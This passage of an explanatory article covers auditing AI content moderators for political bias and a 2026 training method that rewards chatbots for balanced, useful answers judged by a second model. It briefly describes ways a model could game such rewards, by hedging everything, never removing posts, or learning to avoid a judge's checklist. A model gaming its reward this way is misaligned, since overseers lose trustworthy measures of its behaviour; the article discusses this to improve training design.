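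The paper's tests suggest that an AI auditor is weakest on loosely worded rules, which also give a biased moderator the most freedom. The researchers included 77 decisions with spurious justifications. The auditor, combined with a check that the cited rule existed, caught 54 of them, though elsewhere the paper gives the number missed as 39. The missed decisions cited real rules, mostly about subjective matters, and all were decisions to leave up posts that humans had removed.

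A mirrored-pair audit avoids much of this problem because nobody has to judge which decision was right. People from both political sides still need to approve the pairs, since a model that wrote and approved them could leave out the cases it misunderstands.

### Training a model to be consistent

Once an audit has found a bias, the platform has to remove it. Staff can rewrite the policy sentence that causes it or, if the model is the cause, replace the model or train it further.

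In May 2026, Phan and colleagues published a training method that aims to reduce political slant in chatbots' answers. The model writes answers, a second model (the judge) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some prompts, the judge compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gives the highest reward to answers midway between them. A model could reach that midpoint by hedging everything, so this reward also depends on the answer being useful. For other prompts, the judge scores only how directly the answer helps.

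The training used about 500 prompts of each kind and raised the consistency of framing in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5%. The best of the other models tested scored 47.4%. Qwen3-14B's helpfulness score also rose, from 51.6% to 95.1%. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the evaluation, so the gains didn't come merely from fitting the model to one judge. But both judges used the same list of manipulation techniques, and part of the gain may come from learning to avoid what is on the list.

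Phan and colleagues tested the method on chatbots' answers and on the values that models express, such as how they weigh the lives of people with different politics. No published study appears to have tried it on moderation. The method would need changes, because there is no midpoint between removing a post and leaving it up.

A version for AI moderators could reward the model for giving both posts in a mirrored pair the same decision. A model that never removed anything would score perfectly on this alone, so the reward should also depend on following the policy. The rule would also have to apply the same way to both posts in each pair, or the training would teach the model to ignore the rule.

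Posts that the rule leaves open are harder to train on because neither decision is wrong. For these posts, the reward could depend only on whether the model makes the same decision for both sides, leaving it free to be strict or lenient.
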